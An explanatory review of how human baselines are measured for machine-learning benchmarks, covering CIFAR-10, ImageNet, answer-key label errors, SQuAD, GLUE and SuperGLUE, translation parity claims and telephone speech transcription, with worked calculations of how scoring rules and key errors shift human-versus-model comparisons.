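The paper also compares human and model accuracy by type of question. On the 315 candidates, people were most accurate on questions about images, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions, at 76%. Models showed the reverse order on the original questions in the final benchmark, scoring 83% on images and 98% on mathematics and rules. Across 19 skills, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do better on the skills that people found harder. People did worst on logical deduction questions, which the models almost always answered correctly.

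Kelly and colleagues caution that only the order of the categories can be compared, because people and models answered different sets of questions. But the five models used while the questions were being written showed the same order on all 315 candidate questions, which makes it less likely that the later cuts caused the reversal.

In *AppSci-Bench*, by contrast, people and the agent tended to score high on the same tasks, with a correlation of about 0.81. This may partly be because some tasks are scored leniently for everyone, but it also suggests that the reversal in *Humanity's First Exam* is specific to its questions, which the team chose because models failed them.

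Some of the human mistakes were careless. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three of four people left one out or added one. Three of four also named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Both questions look trivial once you know the answer, which is probably why they passed review.

The human data had little effect on the comparison between models. Kelly and colleagues recalculated the results for only the 86 families whose original question all four people had solved. For each model, they measured the gap between its chance of solving a family at least once and its chance of getting all 16 attempts right. The gaps ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 percentage points, compared with 7.6 to 80.1 for all 136 families. This supports the argument for leaving people out when the aim is only to compare models. But the claim that people find the tasks easy needed the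 human test, because without it the 64 questions that failed could have stayed in the benchmark as examples of what people find easy.

Outside researchers can fill only part of the remaining gap. The team has published 112 of the 544 prompts and keeps the rest private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Anyone can measure human consistency on the public prompts, but a human score for the whole benchmark would need the team's cooperation.

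## Human mistakes and mistakes in the answer key: CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

People lose marks when they correctly read an item that has the wrong label in the answer key. On the envelope digits, the four wrong labels lowered each student's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The loss can be much larger with photographs, because some keys contain more mistakes and a photograph often has more than one correct label.

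### How the two kinds of mistake combine

Suppose for now that every item has exactly one true label. Let h be the share of items on which a person is wrong, k the share on which the key is wrong, and c the chance that their wrong answers coincide when both are wrong. If the person's mistakes are independent of the key's, there are three ways to disagree. The person alone is wrong on a share h(1 − k) of the items, the key alone is wrong on k(1 − h), and both are wrong with different labels on hk(1 − c). The measured error rate is the sum:

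d = h + k − hk(1 + c)

With 1,000 photographs, h = 4%, k = 5% and c = 0.5, the person mislabels 40 photographs and the key has 50 wrong labels. Both are wrong on two photographs, and they give the same wrong label on one of them. The person and the key therefore disagree on 38 + 48 + 1 = 87 photographs, so the measured error rate is 8.7%, more than twice the person's true rate of 4%. Someone who made no mistakes would still have a measured error rate of 5%.

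The person's mistakes and the key's mistakes are not independent when the same photograph misleads both the person and whoever wrote the key. A blurred cat, for example, may look like a dog to both. If all 40 of the person's mistakes matched wrong labels in the key, only 10 disagreements would remain and the measured error rate would be 1%. If the person and the key were never wrong on the same photograph, the measured rate would be 9%. The person's true error rate would be 4% in both cases.

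Models have an advantage here because their training labels usually came from the same process as the test labels, so they can learn that process's patterns, including its mistakes. A person who has never studied the training labels can't do this.

### Small photographs in ten categories

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 1,000 for each of ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy describes classifying 400 of them himself. He wrote a program that showed him one photograph at a time, and he pressed a number key for the category. He got about 94% right, missing about 24. With so few images, his long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 9%.

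Karpathy attributed the shortfall to images he considered unfair. The birds belong to many species and appear at many distances and angles, sometimes with only part of the body visible. Cats and dogs were harder still because they appear in so many poses. He could sometimes see a distinctive part, such as a cat's ears, and at other times relied on the colours and surroundings. He did not count his errors by cause, so some could also have come from pressing the wrong number key.

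The best program at the time had an accuracy of about 80%. Karpathy thought it would be hard to do better, though 85% to 90% might be possible. In a 2015 update he noted that programs had reached 95% and that his prediction had been "way off". He had estimated his own accuracy reasonably well by labelling the images himself, but this was a poor guide to what programs could learn.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) ran a far larger test, collecting 511,400 answers, about 51 for each test image, from 2,571 online participants. They published the answers as CIFAR-10H. Each participant classified 200 images by clicking one of ten labels around each one. The instructions asked for quick and accurate answers but set no time limit.

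Peterson and colleagues showed an obvious image every 20 trials as an attention check, and excluded the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these images right. This rule excludes people who click at random, but rarely excludes those whose attention drifts now and then. Someone who guessed on one image in ten would still pass about 95% of the time, and the guesses would add about nine percentage points to their error rate.

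Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution makes people disagree. They trained neural networks on the full spread of human answers to each image. These networks were more accurate on new photographs than networks trained on single labels, by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and two on a set of quite different photographs. Some of the gain may come from training on less extreme labels. But random slips contain no information about a photograph, so the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what the images look like.

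In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) found that participants were unanimous on 35.7% of the CIFAR-10H images, whereas eight neural networks were unanimous on 83.5%. They conclude that models are often confident where people see ambiguity.

The two percentages are less comparable than they look, because one requires about 51 people to agree and the other only eight networks. If every photograph were clear and each person mislabeled a random 2% of them, all 51 people would agree on 0.98⁵¹, or about 36%, of the images, while eight people would agree on 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Random mistakes and group size alone could therefore produce both numbers. The labels people chose are better evidence of ambiguity. Their second most common answer tended to be a similar category, such as horse for deer or dog for cat, whereas random clicks would have been spread over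 all the categories.

Accuracy also varies between groups of people. *CROWDLAB* (2022), a paper on combining labels from several people, selected 511 of the least accurate CIFAR-10H participants, about a fifth of the total. They still averaged 90.9% accuracy. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) describes another set of CIFAR-10 labels, supplied by 747 online workers. Even after the researchers combined the answers for each image, 9.03% of the labels differed from the key, about the same error rate as for single answers from the selected CIFAR-10H participants. According to the paper, some workers may have deliberately submitted poor answers in one batch. Both groups labeled photographs from the same collection, so the people and the way they worked probably explain most of the difference.

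### One annotator and the 5.1% figure

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its competition version has 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. *What I learned competing against a convnet* (Karpathy, 2014) explains why even a perfect observer would not score 100%. To collect pictures of Border Terriers, for example, the organisers searched the internet and then asked people whether each picture showed a Border Terrier, without making them choose among all 1,000 categories. A photograph could pass this check and still contain objects from several other categories, but the answer key gives it only one label.

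The competition partly allowed for this with *top-5* scoring, which counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses matches the label. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, used the same rule to compare two people with GoogLeNet, the neural network that won the 2014 competition. Each person saw a photograph next to a text-searchable list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures per category, and picked five categories. A photograph took about a minute on average, though a difficult dog or bird could take several.

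One annotator, A1, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. A1's error rate was 5.1% (76 images), compared with 6.8% (102 images) for GoogLeNet on the same photographs. The other, A2, practised on only 100 images and labelled 258. A2's error rate was 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a person could still beat the best network, but only with considerable practice.

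The two annotators labeled 204 of the same images, and both got the same five wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, their error rates predict that they would have shared only about one. Russakovsky and colleagues considered the answer key wrong on two of the five, so mistakes in the key explain part of the excess.

Other researchers soon adopted A1's score as the human level. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) calls it the "widely publicized human baseline" and dates the first claims of superhuman accuracy to early 2015, citing a paper by He and colleagues with "Surpassing human-level performance" in its title. Networks of that period had top-5 error rates just under 5%. The difference between 4.9% and A1's 5.1% is three images out of 1,500. With a sample of that size, A1's long-run error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 6%.

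If A2 had become the reference instead, the 2013 competition winner, with an error rate of 11.7%, would already have passed the human level. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa uses the human test to date the progress of image classifiers, putting beginner level at 2012 and superhuman level at 2015. Both dates depend heavily on how long a couple of people practised.

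### Why people got photographs wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues examined the mistakes of A1 and GoogLeNet and counted the main causes.

| Cause | A1 (76 misses) | GoogLeNet (102 misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Overlooked category | 18 | not counted |
| Several objects in the photograph | 12 | 24 |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | not counted |
| Wrong label in the key | about 5 | about 5 |
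| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Colour or contrast filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

Most of A1's mistakes had less to do with eyesight than with knowing or remembering the categories. In the largest group, 28 mistakes, the animal was in plain view but A1 could not tell its breed or species from similar ones. A specialist would presumably have recognised many of these animals. In another 18 cases, A1 did not think of the right category, although it was usually obvious once pointed out. This problem is worse with less practice and accounted for about half of A2's misses.

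The four misses caused by too few examples are a related problem. If all 13 pictures of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, show black dogs, an annotator may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet was trained on the full training set, which covered far more of the variation within each breed.

Photographs with several objects caused 12 of A1's misses. These were often scenes with more than five objects from the category list and no clear main subject, so even five guesses might not include the label in the key. Better knowledge of dogs or a sharper picture would not help, because the annotator has to guess which object the organisers were searching for when they found the photograph.

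Missing information caused few of the human mistakes on ImageNet. None of A1's mistakes came from an object being small or thin, and A1 could often infer what an object was from the scene. For example, a few barely visible feathers near a hand probably belong to a quill. Some ImageNet pictures do lack the necessary information, such as one of a shore that could belong to a lake or the sea, or one of a mixed-breed dog that nobody could classify from a picture alone. Missing information probably matters much more on CIFAR-10, because its pictures are tiny.

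Russakovsky and colleagues do not list lapses as a cause of human errors on ImageNet. Such lapses may have been rare, since someone who spends a minute on a photograph and picks five categories has time to notice a wrong click. Lapses more likely explain errors in CIFAR-10H, where people labeled 200 images in about 15 minutes and could give only one answer for each.

### Scoring photographs with several correct labels

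Shankar and colleagues repeated the human test with a better answer key. Three of them first spent three months reviewing the answers of 72 ImageNet models on 40,683 photographs, marking each distinct answer as correct or incorrect. They found that 18.2% of the photographs from ImageNet's validation set, held-out images commonly used for testing, had more than one correct label. One shows a screen and a coffee mug on a desk, and all three objects are ImageNet categories. Another is labeled "picket fence", although the fence stands behind a wedding party in gowns and suits.

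An answer now counted as correct if it matched any accepted label. The typical model's accuracy was 8.9 percentage points higher under this rule than when a single guess was scored against a single label, and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. Top-5 scoring can be too generous. For example, ImageNet has exactly five kinds of turtle, so a model that recognises a turtle can guess all five.

Five of the paper's authors then trained for the test. They practised on 3,000 images, with extra exercises on groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar categories apart. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds. During the test, the five could consult the guide and 100 example pictures per category, whereas A1 and A2 had 13. Each labelled 2,000 photographs, which typically took about 36 hours. Half the photographs came from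 the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that four of the paper's authors had already assembled by closely following the original procedure.

On the original photographs, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%. The best model of 2020 scored 95.5%, higher than two of them. By the same measure, all five people scored three to nine percentage points higher than the networks of early 2015, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature.

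On the new collection, every person's accuracy stayed within one percentage point of their score on the original photographs, while the best model's accuracy fell to 89.6%. This suggests the models had learned some peculiarities of the original collection that don't help with new photographs.

People and models also had trouble with different categories. On the 590 categories of objects, all five people scored at least 97.0% on the original photographs, while the best model scored 95.0%. Of the ten images that all five people missed, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models missed, 19 had objects as their main label. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Ho-Phuoc (2018) likewise found that images that are easy for people can be hard for networks.

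The human scores in this test may be somewhat too high because the people who took it also helped write the key. After the test, all five reviewed the accepted labels for the 2,000 photographs, adding labels to 531 and modifying them for 239. They could not see their own answers during the review, and they judged models' answers alongside human ones. But they had trained together and agreed on how to distinguish similar categories. If they shared a wrong belief about two species of beetle, it could shape both their answers and the key, and some of their mistakes would go uncounted. They clearly did not approve everything they had agreed on, since there were still images that all five missed.

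Other teams have relabelled the same photographs and produced different answer keys. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) asked five people about each proposed label and estimated how reliable each person was. For animals, it also counted the original label as a sixth vote, because expert websites had informed many of those labels. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The paper discarded the other 3,163, about 6%, because they had no acceptable label. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which follows the recommendations of Shankar and colleagues, also leaves out problematic images, but it accepts answers that reviewers had marked as unclear. Choices like these change the measured error rate even when the answers stay the same.

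Models can also learn which of several objects in a photograph is likely to be in the answer key. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that in nearly a third of the photographs with several objects, the ImageNet label was not the object people considered the main one. Models were still good at predicting the ImageNet label for those photographs, while a person who named the main object would be marked wrong.

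All these results describe the models of their time. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) examined the remaining ImageNet mistakes of much stronger models. On CIFAR-10, a small network intended for phones can now reach an accuracy similar to Karpathy's. Singh and Pakrashi briefly trained an off-the-shelf one on the CIFAR-10 training images and measured 95.1%. Larger classifiers do far better, and as a model makes fewer mistakes, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its measured error.

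### Auditing the answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. Checking every item by hand would have been too expensive, so they first trained a model on each dataset and flagged items where its prediction differed from the original label. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. They saw the original label and the model's suggestion, and chose one, both or neither. The paper counted the original label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

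By this rule, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The figure was 5.83% for ImageNet's validation set (2,916 of 50,000 photographs) and 0.54% for the CIFAR-10 test set (54 of 10,000).

On MNIST, the workers reviewed 100 flagged images and confirmed 15 errors, which amount to 0.15% of the test set. They agreed on a different digit for ten of the 15. For three, most workers saw neither the original digit nor the suggested one, and for two there was no majority, so some of these five may be illegible rather than mislabelled.

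Fifteen images are few, but they matter because the human error rate usually quoted for MNIST, 0.2%, is only 20 images. A person who read every digit correctly would still disagree with the key on its ten clear mistakes. If someone had measured 0.2% against this key, the formula with d = 0.2% and k = 0.1% would give a true human error rate of about 0.1%.

The audit probably missed some errors, since the workers checked only items that a model had flagged. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 photographs, about half of them unflagged. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the online workers, and rejected the key's single label for 16% of the unflagged photographs. On that basis, ImageNet's label error rate would be closer to 20%.

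Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that only 0.3% of the labels were wrong. Much of the gap between that figure and the 20% comes from what counts as an error. In roughly half of the 20%, the original label is correct but another also applies. In about 9% of photographs, the experts preferred a different label or accepted neither, which is still thirty times the earlier estimate. Russakovsky and colleagues found their five wrong labels among 1,500 images by inspecting the mistakes of A1 and GoogLeNet, so they would have missed a wrong label if both had included it among their five guesses. Some categories are also so similar that careful reviewers disagree, and the experts in the later audit initially agreed on only 77% of the images.

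Correcting the answer keys hardly changed the overall ranking of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. But the order changed a lot when Northcutt and colleagues looked only at photographs with a clear correction. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of 34 models on the original wrong labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the systematic mistakes in a key.

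Part of this reversal comes from how the photographs were chosen. A network called ResNet-50 had flagged them and generated the corrections, and the comparison included a photograph only if people agreed with the network's correction. ResNet-50 was therefore bound to do well on the corrected labels, and it rose from 20th place to second. Its smaller relative ResNet-18 may have benefited too. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that small models are better. The general worry is still reasonable, since a model with fewer than 54 errors on CIFAR-10 must match the key on at least one label that the workers did not confirm.

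### Questions without a settled answer

The formula assumes that each item has a true label, which is doubtful for some benchmarks. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) tested people on nine benchmarks covering topics such as irony, morality, social situations and other people's beliefs. They drew 30 items at random from each benchmark and collected 2,685 answers from 117 online participants, about ten per item. On average, people agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time.

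Agreement with the answer key was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88%. It was 73% for recognising irony and 72% for judging whether an action is morally permissible. For judging whether a remark is supportive, it was 45%, below the 50% expected from random answers. For example, the key labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive.

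These figures do not apply to benchmarks in general, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks. Participants also rated each option from 0 to 100 instead of picking one. The researchers had to convert these ratings into definite answers to compare them with the key, and the conversion may have added some disagreement when people were undecided.

Indecision can't explain all of the disagreement, because on some of the irony and fantasy items participants split into two confident groups at opposite ends of the scale. Reading more carefully would not necessarily bring them to agree, and there may be no true label to show which group was wrong. On the test of supportive remarks, a model with a perfect score would agree with these participants only 45% of the time.

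## Matching the task and the scoring: reading, translation and speech

Even with a perfect answer key, a human score may not be comparable with a model's, because the people may have done a slightly different task or researchers may have marked their answers by a different rule. Both problems have affected well-known tests of reading, translation and speech recognition. The models in those tests date from 2016 to 2023 and are much weaker than today's, but the same faults would distort a comparison with any model.

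### Reading and exact wording

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, has more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Online workers wrote the questions and highlighted the answers (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). For each test question, at least two more workers selected the shortest stretch of text that answered it, at a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes.

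The benchmark has two scoring rules. *Exact match* accepts an answer only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, apart from punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

To get a human score, Rajpurkar and colleagues treated the second answer to each question as the human response and the other answers as the key. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were about how much text to include rather than what the answer was.

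In one case the two wordings were "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the first and third workers chose the short version and the second chose the long one, the second answer is treated as the human response and scores zero on exact match. Its F1 score is 0.67, because precision is 2/4 and recall is 2/2. A model that gives the same long answer gets full marks on both measures, because its answer is compared with those of all three workers.

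Suppose now that both wordings are valid on every question, and that 70% of people choose the short one and 30% the long one. A person with two other answers to match will match at least one of them with probability

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) = 0.79

A model that varies its wording in the same proportions as the workers has three answers to match and scores 88%. A model that has learned to always give the short wording scores 97%, because it fails only when all three workers chose the long one. It scores 18 points higher than people, even though it doesn't understand the paragraphs any better.

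The real effect must be smaller, because many questions ask for a name or a date and leave little choice of wording. On a separate development set, people's F1 score was 93.9% when the answer was a date and 82.4% when it was a verb phrase.

*SQuAD*'s method had given a human F1 score of 90.5% on the development questions, but *NewsQA* (2016) reports 80.7% for the same dataset, using a different method. The best published model at the time scored 77.8%, about 13 points below the first human score and three below the second.

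Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, acknowledged that the original method had probably underestimated human accuracy, because it scored a single person. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraphs don't answer. The researchers suggested that workers spend one minute on each question and let them mark it as unanswerable. They collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and used the majority's choice as the human response.

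People scored 86.9% on exact match and 89.5% on F1. On version 1.1 of the original dataset, they scored 82.3% and 91.2%, so the gap between the two measures shrank from almost nine points to less than three. Voting removes unusual wordings, which would narrow the gap. But it can't explain all of the change, because nearly half of the new test questions have no answer and so no wording to disagree about.

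Models passed the human score on exact match before they passed it on F1. In June 2018, Rajpurkar and colleagues mentioned systems that had passed the human exact-match score, while *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* dates the first F1 score above the human level to September 2018. We would expect this order if the strict exact-match rule penalised people for their choice of words. On SQuAD 2.0, models passed the human F1 score in March 2019. The AI Index describes the questions as multiple choice, but the wording problem would not have arisen in that format.

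*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that by 2023 the best systems beat people on exact match by 8.3 points on the original SQuAD and 4.1 points on SQuAD 2.0. The larger lead was on the original dataset, where the human score came from one person's answer. But SQuAD 2.0's new questions were also harder for models, so the difference between the two leads doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

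### Twenty practice questions and a vote

GLUE is a set of nine language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) measured human performance on GLUE to find out how much models could still improve. "Muppet" refers to BERT and BigBird, two leading models of the time.

Online workers first read short instructions for a task and answered 20 practice questions, and they could click to see the correct answers. Those who got at least 65% right could continue. Nangia and Bowman deliberately set this threshold low because they could not stop workers from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task, or 145 for the smallest task, and the majority label became the human answer. People averaged 87.1 across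 the nine tasks, compared with 83.9 for BigBird and 80.5 for BERT.

Nangia and Bowman call their estimate conservative because the workers had so little training, but taking a majority vote raises the score. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. The real gain is smaller because people tend to share some mistakes, but a typical worker would probably still have scored lower than the panel's 87.1.

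On the Quora questions, human workers agreed with the answer key 80.4% of the time and BERT 89.3%. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs from the same source. Nangia and Bowman did not have the original labellers' instructions, and they struggled to write short ones that fitted the labels. The workers had to guess unwritten rules that BERT could learn from its training examples.

The researchers then trained BERT on fewer examples. With 5,000, it still scored above people on the Quora questions, at 82.2%, but with 1,000 it scored below them, at 77.8%. Whether people beat BERT therefore depended on how many examples it was trained on. Matching the number of labelled examples wouldn't make the comparison equal either, because BERT had already learned from a large amount of English text and the workers had been reading for years.

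Nangia and Bowman also scored only the items on which all five workers agreed. The human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. They attribute part of the change to vague instructions that had held people back on the other items. That is plausible for the Quora task, where the human score rose by nine points and BERT's by only three, although BERT still scored higher, 92.5% to 89.4%. But selecting unanimous items also favours people, because a panel is more likely to be wrong when its members disagree.

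### "Superhuman" scores on SuperGLUE

*SuperGLUE* (2019), by Bowman and other researchers, introduced a harder successor to GLUE with ten tasks. It again used a majority vote of five workers after a practice round, but only workers who reached at least the median practice score could continue. Pay averaged $23.75 an hour. This procedure produced the human scores for six tasks, and the other four came from earlier papers that each had their own way of measuring human performance.

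By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* finds that the best systems outscored people on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks. Its most prominent objection to these comparisons is that people usually answered only some of the items. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, they answered 100 of 3,245.

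A random sample doesn't favour either side, but it leaves the human score uncertain. People scored 89.0% on BoolQ and the best model scored 92.4%. With 100 items, the panel's long-run accuracy could plausibly be from 81% to 94%, so the result doesn't establish which was better.

Small samples can't explain the models' two largest leads over people, because people answered the full test set on both tasks. On MultiRC, where the reader judges several possible answers to a question, the best model scored 89.6 and people scored 81.8. On ReCoRD, where the reader fills in a missing name in a news text, the best model scored 96.4 and people scored 91.7.

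For these tasks, the critique points to the pay and the answer key. ReCoRD's workers earned about $3.60 an hour, and MultiRC's pay is unknown. Low pay may well have made people less careful, but nobody repeated the tests at a higher rate. The MultiRC key also contains contradictions. For example, it accepts "Mass of the object" but rejects "The object's mass" as answers to the same question, so anyone who treats the two alike loses a mark.

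The scoring rules for people differed too. MultiRC's human score came from a vote among four people. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the researchers averaged individual scores. Even without a vote, people outscored the best model there, 80.0% to 77.7%. SuperGLUE's overall human score therefore averages panel scores with individual scores. The critique recommends publishing every person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score under a single rule.

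### Translating sentences and translating articles

Exact matching works poorly for translation because a sentence can have many good translations. Researchers can ask people to rate translations instead. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, used such ratings to claim that a Microsoft system had reached the level of professional translators. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the ratings of machine and human translations.

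Hassan and colleagues showed one Chinese sentence from a news article with one English translation to bilingual online workers, who used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. In the main comparison, Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and a new professional translation 68.5, from at least 1,827 ratings each. A second human translation, supplied by the organisers of a 2017 translation competition, averaged 62.1. Hassan and colleagues considered this second translation faulty and based their claim of human parity on the new one.

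Because Hassan and colleagues defined parity as the absence of a significant difference, a small or noisy test is more likely to find it. They guarded against this with six rounds of ratings, three on one set of sentences and one on each of three other sets. After they adjusted the ratings for how strict each worker was, the professional translation scored higher than all of Microsoft's systems in five of the six rounds, though never by a significant margin. The main comparison combined the three rounds on the first set, which included the only round that the machine won. The rounds on the first set involved nearly the same workers, so they are not independent evidence, but the pattern suggests that the human translation may have been slightly better.

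Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, compared the professional translation with the output of Microsoft's best system, both of which Hassan's team had released. They recruited professional translators, who judged some texts as single sentences and others as whole articles of about eight sentences. Four of the translators could see the Chinese text and chose the version that expressed its meaning better. Another four saw only the English versions and chose the better text. All of them could declare a tie. Without the ties, they made these choices:

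| Question and unit of text | Preferred human | Preferred machine |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The translators showed no significant preference between the human and machine translations when judging the meaning of single sentences. This agrees with the Microsoft result, despite different raters and a different rating method. Their preference for the human translation was significant when they judged whole articles. The same group judged both sentences and articles, so the translators' expertise can't explain why the results differed.

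The sentence test missed inconsistencies between sentences, as one six-sentence article about an app shows. The human translator always gave the app's name as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees one sentence at a time might accept "WeChat Move" as a reasonable name, but a reader of the whole article would be unsure whether the names referred to the same app.

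The translators who saw only English preferred the human version even for single sentences. Microsoft's raters had judged only the meaning, so its parity claim depended on judging meaning alone as well as on the unit of text. Still, only a few translators took part, and their agreement was low, at 0.13 to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Läubli and colleagues stress that their study was not a direct replication and that the different outcome doesn't mean either team made an error.

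Researchers soon made stronger claims for newer systems. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined results from a 2019 competition, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) proposed how to test for parity.

### Transcribing telephone calls

Speech recognition is scored against a reference transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words replaced, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "I was in the car" and the transcript is "was in a car", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 2/5, or 40%.

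Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4% for transcribing telephone conversations. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) traced this figure to a "personal communication" with no identifiable test behind it, much like the 0.2% figure for handwritten digits. The Microsoft team therefore measured people on the recordings it used to test its system. These came from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat freely.

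Microsoft sent dozens of hours of speech to a transcription company every week. To measure human error, it included the test recordings in one week's batch without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording, and a second listened and corrected the transcript. Both heard the same short, separate segments as the machine. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for Microsoft's system.

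A team at IBM thought the 5.9% error rate for Switchboard looked rather high next to the older figure of 4%, so it ran its own test with the transcription company Appen. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) describe three transcribers who worked independently and a senior colleague who checked their transcripts. Appen chose them for their past work and familiarised them with the conventions of the reference transcripts. They listened to everything several times, and the first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours per hour of speech.

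| Transcript | Switchboard error rate | CallHome error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, after correction | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
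| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues took the best of the checked transcripts as the human level, with error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. They concluded that their system had not reached parity on Switchboard and was far from it on CallHome.

The result of the Switchboard comparison depends on which human transcripts are used. IBM's three transcribers had an average error rate of 5.7% before their transcripts were checked and 5.3% afterwards, and the 5.5% error rate of IBM's system falls between the two. On CallHome, every human transcript from the IBM test was more accurate than both systems.

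Much of the difference between the two human results on CallHome came from missing words. The ten words that Microsoft's transcribers left out most often account for 444 omissions, including 73 of "I". The corresponding total for IBM's best transcriber is 135. The CallHome test has about 21,600 words, so the difference in these omissions accounts for 1.4 percentage points, almost a third of the gap between 11.3% and 6.8%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that transcribers may leave out words because they are unsure of them or have to work fast.

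Two members of the Microsoft team replied to the IBM result in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017). They explain that they had wanted to measure ordinary professional work rather than the best possible human performance. They point out that IBM picked its best transcriber by the scores on the test itself. That choice lowered the human error rate slightly, from the three checked transcripts' average of 5.3% to 5.1% on Switchboard and from 7.4% to 6.8% on CallHome.

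Stolcke and Droppo also learned from IBM that its transcribers could listen to the entire conversation, which would help with unfamiliar names and speaking styles, especially on CallHome. Microsoft's transcribers heard only segments because its system used no context from one utterance to the next. Giving people and the system the same segments is fair in one sense, but it deprives people of context that they are good at using.

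Microsoft's team also edited the human transcripts to remove systematic differences from the reference, partly by trial and error. Stolcke and Droppo admit that this was effectively "cheating" in favour of the transcribers.

Such conventions matter because the Switchboard result was so close. The difference between 5.9% and 5.8% is about 21 words out of 21,400. The scoring rules treat hesitations such as "uh" as optional, so Microsoft deleted them from the machine's transcript before scoring. Even so, the machine wrote another word in place of a hesitation at least 54 times, and people did so at least 34 times. A slightly different rule for hesitations could have erased the machine's lead or tripled it.

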